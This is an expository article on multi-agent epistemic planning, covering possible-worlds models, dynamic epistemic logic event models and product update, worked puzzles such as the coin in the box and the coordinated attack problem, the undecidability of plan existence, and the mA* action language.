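# Epistemic planning for multiple agents: representing what each agent sees and knows, and the computational cost of goals about others' knowledge

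## What is epistemic planning?

Epistemic planning is a branch of artificial intelligence about finding a sequence of actions after which certain agents know, or do not know, certain things. An agent is anything that acts on information, such as a person, a robot or a program. The things in question can be plain facts, such as where a parcel is, or facts about other agents' knowledge, such as whether a colleague knows where the parcel is. Epistemic planning takes its methods of searching for action sequences from automated planning, and its language for stating who knows what from epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge and belief.

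According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), modern epistemic logic began with Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka interpreted it in terms of possible worlds, as most of the field still does. In the late 1990s logicians added dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how an event changes what everyone knows. In *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, Bolander and Andersen (2011) used these descriptions of events as a planner's actions and named the combination epistemic planning. Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, hosted seminars on the subject in 2014 and 2017. The report on the second seminar, *Epistemic Planning* (Baral, Bolander and colleagues, 2017), describes three largely independent communities coming together: logicians, planning researchers and specialists in knowledge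 representation. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* later devoted a special issue to the subject, with an editorial, *Epistemic planning*, by Belle, Bolander and colleagues (2023).

### Classical planning

Classical planning deals only with facts. A state is a complete list of the facts that hold. An action has a precondition, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and an effect, which makes some facts true and others false. The goal is a condition on facts, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. A single planner knows the complete state, and every action has a single certain effect.

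*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father preparing for his daughter's birthday. He is at home, her present is at the post office, and he wants it at home and wrapped. His plan is to go to the post office, pick up the present, go home and wrap it. Wrapping has the precondition that he has the present, so no plan can begin with it. The state that results from doing action $a$ in state $s$ is written $γ(s, a)$, which is undefined if the precondition of $a$ fails in $s$. A plan $a_1, …, a_n$ solves the problem if applying $γ$ for each action in turn, starting from the initial state $s_0$, ends in a goal state.

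Planners avoid writing this function out. If each of $n$ parcels is either at the post office or at home, there are at least $2^n$ states, while the action descriptions stay the same and the list of initial facts grows only linearly with $n$. Researchers therefore measure the difficulty of a planning problem relative to the length of its compact description.

*DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of the parcel problem in which the goal includes what others know. A parent wants to have the parcel, wants her husband to know this so that he does not go to the post office in vain, and wants their daughter not to know it. Suppose the parent can walk home either while the daughter is at the window or while she is at school. Either way, the parent ends up at home with the parcel. If the daughter is at the window, she sees the parcel and the goal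 fails, but if she is at school, the goal can still be achieved. A classical state lists the same facts in both cases, so no condition on classical states can distinguish them.

One could add "the daughter knows about the parcel" as another fact. Whoever writes the actions would then have to specify when each action changes that fact, then do the same for the husband's knowledge of the daughter's knowledge, and so on without end. This is workable up to a fixed depth. The compiler in *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must reason about one another's knowledge, adds one layer of new facts for "agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table" and a second for "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows".

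A single agent's uncertainty is much simpler to represent. If Bolander's father is unsure which of two post offices has the present, planners replace the state with a belief state, which is a set of ordinary states. Here the set has two members, one with the present at the first office and one with it at the second. The father knows whatever is true in every member, so he knows that the present is at one of the two offices, but not which one. He can still make a plan that is sure to work, by trying both offices before going home. A set is enough here because he cannot tell its members apart. The set also determines what he knows about his own knowledge, and a second copy of a member would add no information.

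Even for one agent, a set of possibilities alone does not distinguish what the agent doesn't know while planning from what it still won't know when it acts. At home, the father cannot predict whether the first office will have the present, but he will know once he has tried it. Bolander therefore records which possibilities the father will still be unable to tell apart when he carries out the plan. This record becomes necessary when there are several agents.

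### The coin in the box

*An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) gives a standard example with three agents. Agents A, B and C are in a room with a locked box that contains a coin. None of them knows which side of the coin is up, and only A has the key. Once the box is open, an agent who is looking at it can peek inside and learn which side is up. Anyone else looking at the box notices the peek and learns that the other agent now knows which side is up, but doesn't learn which side it is. An agent can also distract another agent so that they stop looking at the box, or signal to another agent to look at it. All of this is common knowledge in the room.

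A wants to know which side of the coin is up, and she wants B, but not C, to know that she knows. Baral and colleagues give a four-step plan in which A distracts C, signals B, opens the box and peeks. The number of steps she needs depends on who is looking at the box at the start. In an earlier version, in *Logic Programming for Finding Models in the Logics of Knowledge* (2010), A and C are looking and B is not, so A needs all four steps. In the initial state that Baral and colleagues write down, all three are looking. A then doesn't need to signal B, and under their rules she can't, because an agent can signal only someone who is not looking. She still has to distract C, open the box and peek, and she must distract C before she peeks so that C doesn't see her do it.

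Let $h$ stand for "the coin lies heads up" and $K_A h$ for "A knows that $h$". A knows which side is up if $K_A h ∨ K_A ¬h$ holds, which one can shorten to $Kw_A h$, "A knows whether $h$". The goal is then

$$Kw_A h \;∧\; K_B Kw_A h \;∧\; ¬K_C Kw_A h.$$

The third part already holds at the start, because A does not yet know whether $h$, so C cannot know that A does. The difficulty is making the first two parts true while keeping the third true. A cautious A might also want to *know* that C does not know, written $K_A ¬K_C Kw_A h$. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) has a goal of this kind for communication protocols, in which Bob wants to know that his roommate Charlie does not know the content of a message.

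### Possible worlds and epistemic states

A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as some agent can tell. An epistemic state, which logicians also call a pointed Kripke model, has four ingredients: a set of possible worlds, a list of the facts that hold in each world, one world marked as the actual one, and for each agent $a$ a relation $R_a$ between worlds. That $w R_a v$ holds means that if $w$ were the actual world, $a$ would consider $v$ possible. The truth condition for knowledge is

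$$K_a φ \text{ holds at } w \text{ if and only if } φ \text{ holds at every } v \text{ with } w R_a v.$$

Agent $a$ knows a formula $φ$ when $φ$ holds in every world that $a$ considers possible. Since $φ$ can itself contain knowledge operators, the same rule covers knowledge about knowledge.

The starting state of the coin example has two worlds, *heads* and *tails*, which differ only in how the coin lies. In both, the box is closed, A has the key and all three agents are looking. In a diagram, each world is a circle, and if the coin lies heads up, *heads* has a double rim to mark it as the actual world. Each agent has an arrow from each world to the other and a loop from each world to itself. At *heads*, A does not know $h$, because one of her arrows leads to *tails*, where $h$ is false. She does not know $¬h$ either, because her loop leads back to *heads*, where $h$ is true. The same is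 true at *tails*, so $Kw_A h$ is false in both worlds, and all three agents know that A does not know which side is up.

If A opens the box and peeks while B and C watch, her arrows between the two circles disappear and her loops stay. At *heads* she knows $h$, and at *tails* she knows $¬h$. B's and C's arrows still join the circles, so neither of them knows the side. But $Kw_A h$ holds in both circles, so B knows that A knows. The problem is that C also knows that A knows.

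As long as indistinguishability runs both ways, no arrangement of arrows between these two worlds reaches the goal. C would have to consider possible a world where A does not know the side, and if A can tell *heads* from *tails* in one of the worlds she can do so in the other. The state needs two more worlds, in which the coin lies as before but A has not peeked. Keeping the side of the coin as the only fact, one state that satisfies the goal looks like this, with $w_1$ as the actual world:

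| World | Coin | A considers possible | B considers possible | C considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | heads | $w_1$ | $w_1, w_2$ | all four |
| $w_2$ | tails | $w_2$ | $w_1, w_2$ | all four |
| $w_3$ | heads | $w_3, w_4$ | $w_3, w_4$ | all four |
| $w_4$ | tails | $w_3, w_4$ | $w_3, w_4$ | all four |

From $w_1$, B considers only $w_1$ and $w_2$ possible, and A knows the side in both. C also considers $w_3$ possible, where A does not know the side. The worlds $w_1$ and $w_3$ contain the same facts and differ only in what the agents know there. A set of fact lists would merge them, so representing several agents' knowledge requires relations between worlds, while a set is enough for one agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for any fixed finite size, some formula about knowledge of knowledge needs a larger model. Even with a single fact, there are therefore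 infinitely many different epistemic states.

### Knowledge, belief and S5

In the table every agent's relation divides the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. Mathematicians call such a relation an equivalence relation, and the logic that goes with it is S5, the standard logic of knowledge. It rests on three principles beyond ordinary reasoning, each of which corresponds to a property of the arrows:

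- Whatever an agent knows is true ($K_a φ → φ$). This requires a loop at every world.
- An agent who knows something knows that she knows it ($K_a φ → K_a K_a φ$). This requires that wherever two arrows of hers lead in succession, a single arrow leads directly.
- An agent who does not know something knows that she does not ($¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ$). This requires that any two worlds she considers possible from the same world have arrows to each other.

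Philosophers dispute the last two, and Hintikka himself rejected the third. In any possible-worlds model, whatever its arrows look like, an agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows, so planning with these models means assuming that every agent reasons perfectly.

In the coin example, the more pressing problem is with the first principle. In the table, C suspects that A may have peeked. In the story, C has been looking elsewhere and suspects nothing, so from every world C considers only $w_3$ and $w_4$ possible. C then falsely believes that A does not know the side. No relation in S5 can represent this. If an agent falsely believes $φ$, then $φ$ is false in the actual world but true in every world the agent considers possible, so the actual world cannot be one of them. The relation therefore has no loop at the actual world and is not an equivalence relation, as S5 requires.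 Baral and colleagues treat the agents' attitudes in their own example as beliefs, since otherwise C would end up with false knowledge.

The usual logic of belief, KD45, keeps the second and third principles but weakens the first to consistency, which requires only that an agent consider at least one world possible. C can therefore hold false beliefs, but correcting them is hard. Suppose a truthful announcement that A knows the side removes every world where she does not. That eliminates $w_3$ and $w_4$, the only worlds C considered possible. C then has no arrows left, so the truth condition for belief holds trivially for every formula, and C "believes" everything, including contradictions. Baral and colleagues leave the correction of false beliefs out of this first version of their language. Many papers write $K$ for both knowledge and belief, and the properties of the relation determine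 which one it means.

### Nested and shared knowledge

The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. A plain fact has depth 0. Negation does not change the depth, a conjunction has the depth of its deeper part, and putting $K_a$ in front adds 1. The goal of the coin example has depth 2, because $K_B$ stands in front of a formula about what A knows. The cautious version, in which A knows that C does not know, has depth 3.

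A group can also have knowledge, in several senses that Halpern and Moses (1990) arrange in a hierarchy in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. At the bottom is distributed knowledge, which is what someone would know if they knew everything that each member knows. If one agent knows $q$ and another knows that $q$ implies $p$, the two have distributed knowledge of $p$ even though neither may know it. Higher up, everyone in the group knows $p$, and above that, everyone knows that everyone knows $p$. At the top is common knowledge, where "everyone knows that" can be repeated any finite number of times before $p$ and the resulting statement is still true.

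They illustrate the gap between the levels with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose that exactly two children, Alice and Bob, are muddy. Every child sees at least one muddy forehead, so everyone knows that somebody is muddy. But Alice can't tell whether she is muddy herself. If she were clean, Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows somebody is muddy. Their father then announces that at least one child is muddy. The children already knew this, but the announcement makes it common knowledge. He then asks whether anyone can prove that they themselves are muddy. Alice and Bob both say no the first time, but each can then work out from the other's "no" that they are muddy, and can say yes when he asks again. Without the announcement, they would keep saying no however many times he asked.

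Arrows make both ends of the hierarchy easy to check. A group has distributed knowledge of $p$ if $p$ holds in every world that all the members consider possible, since a member who has ruled out a world rules it out for the group. The group has common knowledge of $p$ if $p$ holds in every world that can be reached from the actual world by following the members' arrows, in any order and for any number of steps. At the start of the coin example, it is common knowledge that the box is closed, because it is closed in both worlds. A formula built from the operators $K_a$ alone has finite depth and so cannot express common knowledge, which is why logicians give common knowledge its own operator.

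### How hard a planning problem can be

Bolander and colleagues define an epistemic planning task as an initial epistemic state, a finite set of actions and a goal formula. Each action is an event model, a structure of possible events that resembles an epistemic state. The plan existence problem is to decide whether any sequence of the actions reaches the goal. Computer scientists classify such yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs as the input grows.

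The class NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, as anyone can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve one. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, regardless of time. Classical planning is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. With $n$ facts there are at most $2^n$ states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them, so an algorithm may not have enough memory to write the plan down. It can still decide whether a plan exists by trying each state as a possible halfway point and checking whether a plan of half the length leads there and another leads from there to the goal. It uses the same memory for the second half as for the first. Repeated halving takes about $n$ levels, each of which stores only a few states.

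The classes $k$-EXPTIME lie above PSPACE. Their problems can be solved in time bounded by a tower of $k$ exponentials with a polynomial $p(n)$ at the top, where $n$ is the input size. The bound is $2^{p(n)}$ for $k = 1$ and $2^{2^{p(n)}}$ for $k = 2$. If $p(n) = n$ and $n = 10$, the first bound is 1,024 steps and the second is a number with 309 digits.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however much time and memory it has. For a single agent with S5 knowledge, whether a plan exists is decidable, because finitely many facts allow only finitely many belief states, and a search through them must end. With several agents, there are infinitely many epistemic states. Bolander and Andersen showed that a systematic search will still find a plan whenever one exists, but may run forever when none does. No algorithm can avoid this in general, so the problem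 is undecidable. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) closed the last open case by proving that the problem remains undecidable even when actions change no facts and their preconditions have modal depth at most 1.

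## How do actions change what agents know about one another?

The coin example starts from a state with two possible worlds, and the state that meets A's goal has four. A planner must compute the goal state from the initial one and a description of what A does. Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, proposed describing an action with the same kind of structure as an epistemic state. Agents can be unsure which event has just taken place, just as they can be unsure which world is the actual one.

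### Event models and the product update

An event model has a finite set $E$ of possible events, one of which is the actual event, and a relation $Q_a$ between events for each agent $a$. If $e Q_a f$ holds, then when $e$ takes place, $a$ considers it possible that $f$ did. Each event $e$ has a precondition $pre(e)$, a formula that must be true for $e$ to occur. For each fact $p$ it also has a postcondition $post(e)(p)$, a formula whose truth value before the event becomes the truth value of $p$ after it. If the event doesn't affect $p$, this formula is $p$ itself. Baltag and his co-authors considered only actions that change no facts and mentioned fact-changing actions as an easy extension. Planners need this extension because most plans involve moving or opening something.

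The product update combines a state with an event model. Let $W$ be the set of worlds in the old state and $R_a$ the relation for agent $a$. The new state has the worlds

$$W' = \{(w, e) \;:\; w ∈ W,\; e ∈ E,\; pre(e) \text{ holds at } w\},$$

the relations

$$(w, e)\, R'_a\, (v, f) \text{ if and only if } w R_a v \text{ and } e Q_a f,$$

and, at each new world, the facts

$$V'(w, e) = \{p \;:\; post(e)(p) \text{ holds at } w\}.$$

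The new actual world pairs the old actual world with the actual event. The action can occur only if the old actual world satisfies that event's precondition.

The update makes one new world for each old world and each event that could have occurred there. In a new world, an agent considers another new world possible if she considered its old world possible and also considers its event possible. Each new world keeps the facts of its old world, except those the event changes.

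A's peek into the box is modeled with three events. In $e_h$ she peeks and sees heads, with precondition $h$. In $e_t$ she peeks and sees tails, with precondition $¬h$. In $n$ nothing happens, and the precondition is $⊤$, a formula that is always true. A can tell all three apart. B is watching and can tell a peek from no peek, but not $e_h$ from $e_t$. Suppose C is unsure whether A peeked and can't tell any of the three events apart. Two worlds and three events make six pairs, but $e_h$ cannot occur at *tails* or $e_t$ at *heads*. The remaining four are $w_1 = (heads, e_h)$, $w_2 = (tails, e_t)$, $w_3 = (heads, n)$ and $w_4 = (tails, n)$.

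The rule for relations then gives the state that satisfied A's goal. A cannot tell $w_3$ from $w_4$, because the event is $n$ in both worlds and she could not tell *heads* from *tails* before. She can tell $w_1$ from $w_2$, because she can tell their events apart. B's and C's relations follow in the same way. If C suspects nothing, all of C's arrows between events lead to $n$ instead, which gives C the false belief from the story. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) has an example with the same three-event pattern, in which Anne may or may not have read a letter and two worlds again become four.

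An event model describes only what agents can observe of an action, while the state represents what they already knew. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* illustrates this with two card players. Bob leaves his card face down and goes out of the room, and Ann may have looked at it. The event model includes an event in which she looks and sees a white card, although Bob knows that his card is red. The precondition of that event fails in every world Bob considers possible, so after the update he still doesn't consider it possible that Ann saw a white card. A planner can therefore use the same description of an action in any state.

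The rule for relations also implies that agents never forget. If an agent could tell two worlds apart before an action, she can still tell apart any worlds that come from them. If the relations between events are equivalence relations, an action also preserves the properties of knowledge, turning any S5 state into another S5 state. This follows from a general theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. Actions don't always preserve the properties of belief, as shown by the announcement that left C with no possible worlds.

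### The coordinated attack problem

Two generals, $a$ and $b$, are in separate camps and will win only if they attack at the same time. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may catch on the way. Bolander and colleagues formalise this classic problem with three propositions: $d$ means that general $a$ will attack at dawn, $m_a$ that the messenger is with general $a$, and $m_b$ that he is with general $b$. If $m_a$ and $m_b$ are both false, the enemy has caught the messenger.

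The start state has two worlds. In the actual world, $w_1$, both $d$ and $m_a$ are true. In $w_2$, only $m_a$ is true. General $a$ knows his own decision, so he can tell the two worlds apart, but $b$ cannot.

The action $send_{ab}$ has two events:

- The delivery $e_1$ has precondition $d ∧ m_a$. It makes $m_a$ false and $m_b$ true.
- The capture $e_2$ has precondition $⊤$. It makes both $m_a$ and $m_b$ false.

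General $a$ cannot tell these events apart because he stays in his camp, but general $b$ can because he sees whether the messenger arrives. The delivery is the actual event. A second action, $send_{ba}$, is the same with the generals' roles exchanged.

Applying $send_{ab}$ to the start state produces a chain of three worlds; the fourth combination, $(w_2, e_1)$, is excluded because $d$ is false at $w_2$. In the actual world, $(w_1, e_1)$, the messenger has reached $b$. General $a$ cannot tell this from $(w_1, e_2)$, where the enemy has caught the messenger. There, $b$ would have heard nothing and could not tell that world from $(w_2, e_2)$, where $a$ never decided to attack. In the actual world, $b$ now knows $d$ because he considers no other world possible, but $a$ does not know that $b$ knows $d$.

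General $b$ sends the messenger back to confirm, $a$ confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each delivery makes the chain longer:

| Deliveries | Worlds | Who cannot tell neighbouring worlds apart, starting from the actual one | Now true | Still false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | $b$ | $d$ | $K_b d$ |
| 1 | 3 | $a$, $b$ | $K_b d$ | $K_a K_b d$ |
| 2 | 4 | $b$, $a$, $b$ | $K_a K_b d$ | $K_b K_a K_b d$ |
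| 3 | 5 | $a$, $b$, $a$, $b$ | $K_b K_a K_b d$ | $K_a K_b K_a K_b d$ |

The capture event can occur in any world, so every update keeps a copy of the whole chain. The delivery event can occur only where $d$ is true and the messenger is with the sender, which holds only in the actual world. Each action therefore adds exactly one world, so there are $n + 2$ worlds after $n$ deliveries.

The generals have shared knowledge of order $k$ if "everyone knows that", repeated $k$ times before $d$, gives a true statement. This depends only on the worlds within $k$ steps of the actual world. After $n$ deliveries, $d$ is false only in the last world of the chain, $n + 1$ steps away, so the generals have shared knowledge of order $n$ but not $n + 1$. Common knowledge requires $d$ to be true in every reachable world, including the last one, so $d$ never becomes common knowledge.

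A plan with $n$ actions achieves the goal of shared knowledge of order $n$, but no plan achieves common knowledge. The plan for order $n$ works because the actual event of each action is a delivery. Neither general can count on delivery when he sends the messenger, so this is a plan for an outside planner who knows that the messenger will get through.

The generals need common knowledge because neither dares to attack alone. After one delivery, $b$ knows about the attack, but $a$ can't be sure that he does. After the second, $a$ is sure, but $b$ doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, so he fears that $a$ will stay in camp. However many messages are delivered, the sender of the last one can't be sure it arrived. Halpern and Moses proved that under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. *A computer scientist looks at game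 theory* pairs this with a second theorem, that where messages can get lost, it never becomes common knowledge that one has arrived. Together, the theorems imply that if the generals start without a plan to attack, no correct protocol will ever lead them to attack.

### Finitely many facts, infinitely many states

Three facts have at most eight combinations of truth values, so a classical planner would have at most eight states to search. But the two message actions can produce infinitely many epistemic states. No two of these are equivalent, because each new delivery makes true a formula about shared knowledge that was false in every earlier state.

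Updates can also produce duplicate worlds. If two worlds contain the same facts and no formula about knowledge can distinguish them, a planner can merge them, which logicians call bisimulation contraction. Bolander considers it indispensable in practice, because sequences of updates otherwise tend to produce very large models. But it can't shorten the generals' chain. After three deliveries, the three middle worlds all contain $d$ and nothing else, but they lie at different distances from the world where $d$ is false, so deep enough formulas can distinguish them.

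In this example, a planner whose goal is common knowledge has only one applicable action in each state, because the messenger is always with one general or the other. The search follows a single endless path that never repeats a state, so it never establishes that the goal is unreachable.

The growth matters less if the goal has a fixed depth. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) uses a weaker notion of equality, where two states are equal if they agree on all formulas up to some modal depth $b$. After at least $b$ deliveries, two more lead to an equal state in this sense, because the messenger is back where he was and the world without $d$ is too far away for a formula of depth $b$ to reach. The infinite path therefore contains only finitely many different states up to any fixed depth.

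### A plan made only of announcements

In the coordinated attack problem, knowledge spreads through messages that might not arrive. States shrink instead when everyone hears everything. Bolander and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the consecutive numbers puzzle, which van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2015) present with two players, Anne and Bill. Anne receives an even number and Bill an odd one, both between 0 and $N$. Each sees only their own number, and both know the numbers are consecutive. They may say only "I know your number" or "I don't know your number", and they must tell the truth. The goal is for each to know the other's number.

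Let $N = 6$, and suppose Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. Writing Anne's number first, there are six possible worlds:

$$(0,1),\quad (2,1),\quad (2,3),\quad (4,3),\quad (4,5),\quad (6,5).$$

Anne cannot tell $(2,1)$ from $(2,3)$, or $(4,3)$ from $(4,5)$. Bill cannot tell $(0,1)$ from $(2,1)$, $(2,3)$ from $(4,3)$, or $(4,5)$ from $(6,5)$. The worlds again form a chain, this time with the actual world second from one end.

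A truthful public announcement of a formula is an event model with a single event, whose precondition is that formula. The update keeps the worlds where the formula is true and removes the rest. The plan has two steps:

1. Anne says that she doesn't know Bill's number. This would be false at $(0,1)$, where only 1 can follow her 0, and at $(6,5)$, where Bill could not have 7. Four worlds remain.
2. Bill says that he knows Anne's number. With $(0,1)$ gone, this is true at $(2,1)$, and with $(6,5)$ gone, it is true at $(4,5)$. In the two middle worlds it is false, so they disappear.

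Only $(2,1)$ and $(4,5)$ remain. Both players can tell them apart from their own numbers, so each now knows the other's number. The order of the statements matters. If Bill had begun by saying that he didn't know Anne's number, he would have ruled out no worlds, because this is true in all six at the start.

With $N = 2$ and the same two numbers, there is no plan. The only worlds are $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$. In both, Anne knows that Bill has 1, and Bill doesn't know Anne's number. The only truthful announcements are therefore that Anne knows and that Bill does not. Both are true in both worlds, so they remove neither world, no matter how often they are repeated. With $N = 4$, Bill can learn Anne's number, but Anne never learns his. Anne's "I don't know" removes $(0,1)$ and $(4,3)$ and leaves $(2,1)$ and $(2,3)$, so Bill knows her number. He would know it in both remaining worlds, so Anne learns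 nothing when he tells her that he knows.

Here a planner can establish that no plan exists. It tries every announcement the players could truthfully make, finds that none leads to a new state, and stops.

### Who can tell which events apart

Actions differ in what the agents who do not take part notice. In a public announcement, everyone receives the same information and this is common knowledge. In a semi-private announcement, some agents learn whether a formula is true, while the others notice that they are learning it but not what the answer is. In a private announcement, the others suspect nothing. The coin example has a version of each, if one starts from the two worlds *heads* and *tails* and supposes that the coin in fact lies heads up:

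| Action | Preconditions of the events | What the others think happened | Worlds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone says aloud that the coin lies heads up | $h$ | exactly that | 1 |
| A peeks while B and C watch | $h$; $¬h$ | A saw heads or A saw tails | 2 |
| A peeks and nobody notices | $h$; $⊤$ | nothing | 3 |
| A peeks, B watches and C is unsure | $h$; $¬h$; $⊤$ | B: A saw one side or the other; C: any of the three | 4 |

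In the third row, the worlds after the update are $(heads, e_h)$, $(heads, n)$ and $(tails, n)$. A considers only the first world possible and knows that the coin lies heads up. B and C consider only the other two possible and falsely believe that A knows no more than before. Representing deception takes only a little more, as in an action described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where one agent privately learns that $p$ is true while everyone else believes that she has privately learned that it is false.

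One action can look different to different groups. Bolander describes a father who telephones a post office employee to ask whether a parcel is there. The father and the employee know what she answers. People in the room with the father hear him ask but don't hear the reply, and an employee at a second post office doesn't suspect that anyone has called. The event model needs an event for "yes", one for "no", one for "I don't know" and one in which nothing happens, with different arrows for each of the three groups.

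Event models are hard to write by hand. Baltag and colleagues report that they needed several attempts to model a single announcement in front of a suspicious outsider. The same action can also need different models in different situations. For example, A's peek needs a different model when C is watching. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) gives this complexity as the reason researchers have developed higher-level languages that generate event models from simpler descriptions.

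### Why public actions never enlarge the state

An old world has one copy in the new state for every event whose precondition holds there. The number of new worlds is therefore

$$|W'| = \sum_{w ∈ W} \big|\{e ∈ E : pre(e) \text{ holds at } w\}\big|.$$

A public action has only one event, so each old world has at most one copy and the state can't grow. This is still true if the action changes facts, as when A opens the box in front of everyone. A semi-private announcement has two events, but their preconditions are a formula and its negation, so exactly one event is possible in each world and the number of worlds stays the same. Bolander and colleagues call an action separable if no two of its events are ever possible in the same world, and they show that such actions never enlarge a state.

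Private actions are not separable. Agents who notice nothing still consider all the old worlds possible, so the update must keep a copy of each and add the worlds in which something did happen. Baltag and colleagues count the worlds in a version of the muddy children puzzle with three children, two of them dirty. Everyone knows that at least one child is dirty, which leaves seven possible worlds. The two dirty children then say that they don't know whether they are dirty. If the third child hears them, five worlds remain. If she is asleep, there are 12, the seven old ones and five new ones. If she is pretending to sleep and suspects that she heard whispering, while the other two believe she is asleep, there are 24.

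A later announcement can reverse this growth. In another variant, the third child wakes up, and all three know that she suspects the others have talked. This gives 14 worlds. If the two dirty children then openly announce that they know whether they are dirty, the remaining worlds are equivalent to a single world in which everyone knows who is dirty.

If all the available actions are separable, the number of worlds never exceeds the number at the start, so a search must end, as it does for a single agent. If the actions also change no facts, each one either removes a world, removes an arrow or does nothing, so a plan never needs more steps than there are worlds and arrows to remove. Separability is stricter than necessary. It would be enough that no world the actions can lead to allows two events of the same action, but as Bolander and colleagues point out, that is hard to check in advance,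 whereas separability depends only on the preconditions.

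## How does a planner state who notices an action?

When A peeks into the box, B and C may each be watching or not, so her peek alone needs four event models, and the peeks of all three agents need twelve. Ten agents need $10 · 2^9 = 5{,}120$, although they all describe the same act. Burigana and Fabiano (2026), in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, want to avoid this repetition by describing a kind of action once, without naming the agents who watch it.

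Another problem is that an ordinary event model has B's view of the action built into it, although whether B notices the peek depends on where B is looking, which is part of the state. Someone could add a precondition about who is looking to each of the four models, but would then have to do the same for every other action. Baral and colleagues instead attach observability conditions to actions, of the form "agent $i$ observes action $a$ if formula $f$ holds", and the planner computes the event model from these conditions and the current state.

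### Full, partial and oblivious observers

The language $m\mathcal{A}+$, introduced under that name in 2015 and called $m\mathcal{A}^*$ in later versions, sorts agents into three groups for each action. Full observers notice the action and learn its outcome, partial observers notice it but do not learn the outcome, and oblivious agents do not notice it.

The statement "X **observes** a **if** φ" makes X a full observer whenever φ holds, and "X **aware_of** a **if** φ" makes X a partial observer. *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (2020) notes that an agent is oblivious unless a statement puts her in another group. *Logic Programming for Finding Models in the Logics of Knowledge* (2010) describes a forerunner that listed the performers and observers inside each action law. The later language has separate statements for observation, so an agent can move from one group to another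 during a plan.

Actions also come in three types. World-altering actions change facts ("a **causes** ℓ"), sensing actions reveal whether a fact holds ("a **determines** f"), and announcements pass on a formula about facts ("a **announces** φ"). The statement "**executable** a **if** ψ" gives the condition under which an action can be done. The action's type and the three groups determine the event model. In the table, $n$ is the event in which nothing happens, with precondition $⊤$.

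| Action type | Events and preconditions | Full observers | Partial observers | Oblivious agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-altering | $e$: $ψ$, with the effects; $n$ | tell $e$ from $n$ | not allowed | think $n$ happened |
| Sensing $f$ | $e_1$: $ψ ∧ f$; $e_2$: $ψ ∧ ¬f$; $n$ | tell all three apart | cannot tell $e_1$ from $e_2$ | think $n$ happened |
| Announcing $φ$ | $e_1$: $ψ ∧ φ$; $e_2$: $ψ ∧ ¬φ$; $n$ | tell all three apart | cannot tell $e_1$ from $e_2$ | think $n$ happened |

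For a sensing action, the actual event is $e_1$ if $f$ is true and $e_2$ if it is false. For an announcement, it is always $e_1$, because agents in this language announce only what is true. Public, semi-private and private announcements need no separate treatment, because they differ only in how agents observe them. An announcement is public if all agents are full observers, semi-private if some are full observers and the rest are partial observers, and private if some are full observers and the rest are oblivious.

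The missing entry in the first row leads to an awkward result in one of Baral and colleagues' examples, where a blind agent and a sighted one share a room and either can flip the light switch. Only the sighted agent counts as an observer, so if the blind agent flips the switch, her beliefs about the light don't change, as if she didn't know what she had just done.

### The coin in the box as a planning problem

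The peek takes four statements:

```
executable peek(X) if opened, looking(X)
peek(X) determines tail
X observes peek(X)
Y aware_of peek(X) if looking(Y)
```

The original also requires X to believe that the box is open and that she is looking at it. Opening the box, distracting and signalling are all world-altering actions. The agent who opens the box and anyone looking at it fully observe the opening. `distract(X,Y)` makes `looking(Y)` false, `signal(X,Y)` makes it true, and only X and Y observe these two actions.

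Suppose the box is open, the coin lies heads up, and everyone knows that A and B are looking at the box and C is not. Before A peeks, the planner checks the conditions and finds that A is a full observer, B is a partial observer and C is oblivious. It then builds the sensing model from the table. This is the previous section's three-event model, in the version where C suspects nothing. The update achieves A's goal and leaves C with the false belief from the story.

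Neither distracting nor signalling tells anyone anything about the coin. They become steps in the plan because they change the group an agent belongs to when A peeks. Take the version of the story in which A and C are looking at the start and B is not, and suppose that A opens the box just before she peeks:

| What A does first | Partial observers of the peek | Oblivious agents | Does A reach her goal? |
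|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C | B | No, C knows that she knows and B does not |
| Distracts C | none | B, C | No, B does not know that she knows |
| Signals B | B, C | none | No, C knows that she knows |
| Distracts C and signals B | B | C | Yes |

A planner can find the last row by ordinary search, because both actions change a fact that appears in the conditions for noticing the peek.

Baral and colleagues also work out what the agents believe after all four steps. A knows which side is up and believes that B believes she knows. B believes that A knows but doesn't know the side himself, and C believes that none of the three knows. The number of worlds grows from 2 to 16 over the first three actions, each of which leaves someone oblivious and doubles the count. The peek adds one more for each of the 8 worlds in which the box is open, for a total of 24. Only 7 of these can affect any agent's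 beliefs, because no chain of arrows leads from the actual world to the other 17.

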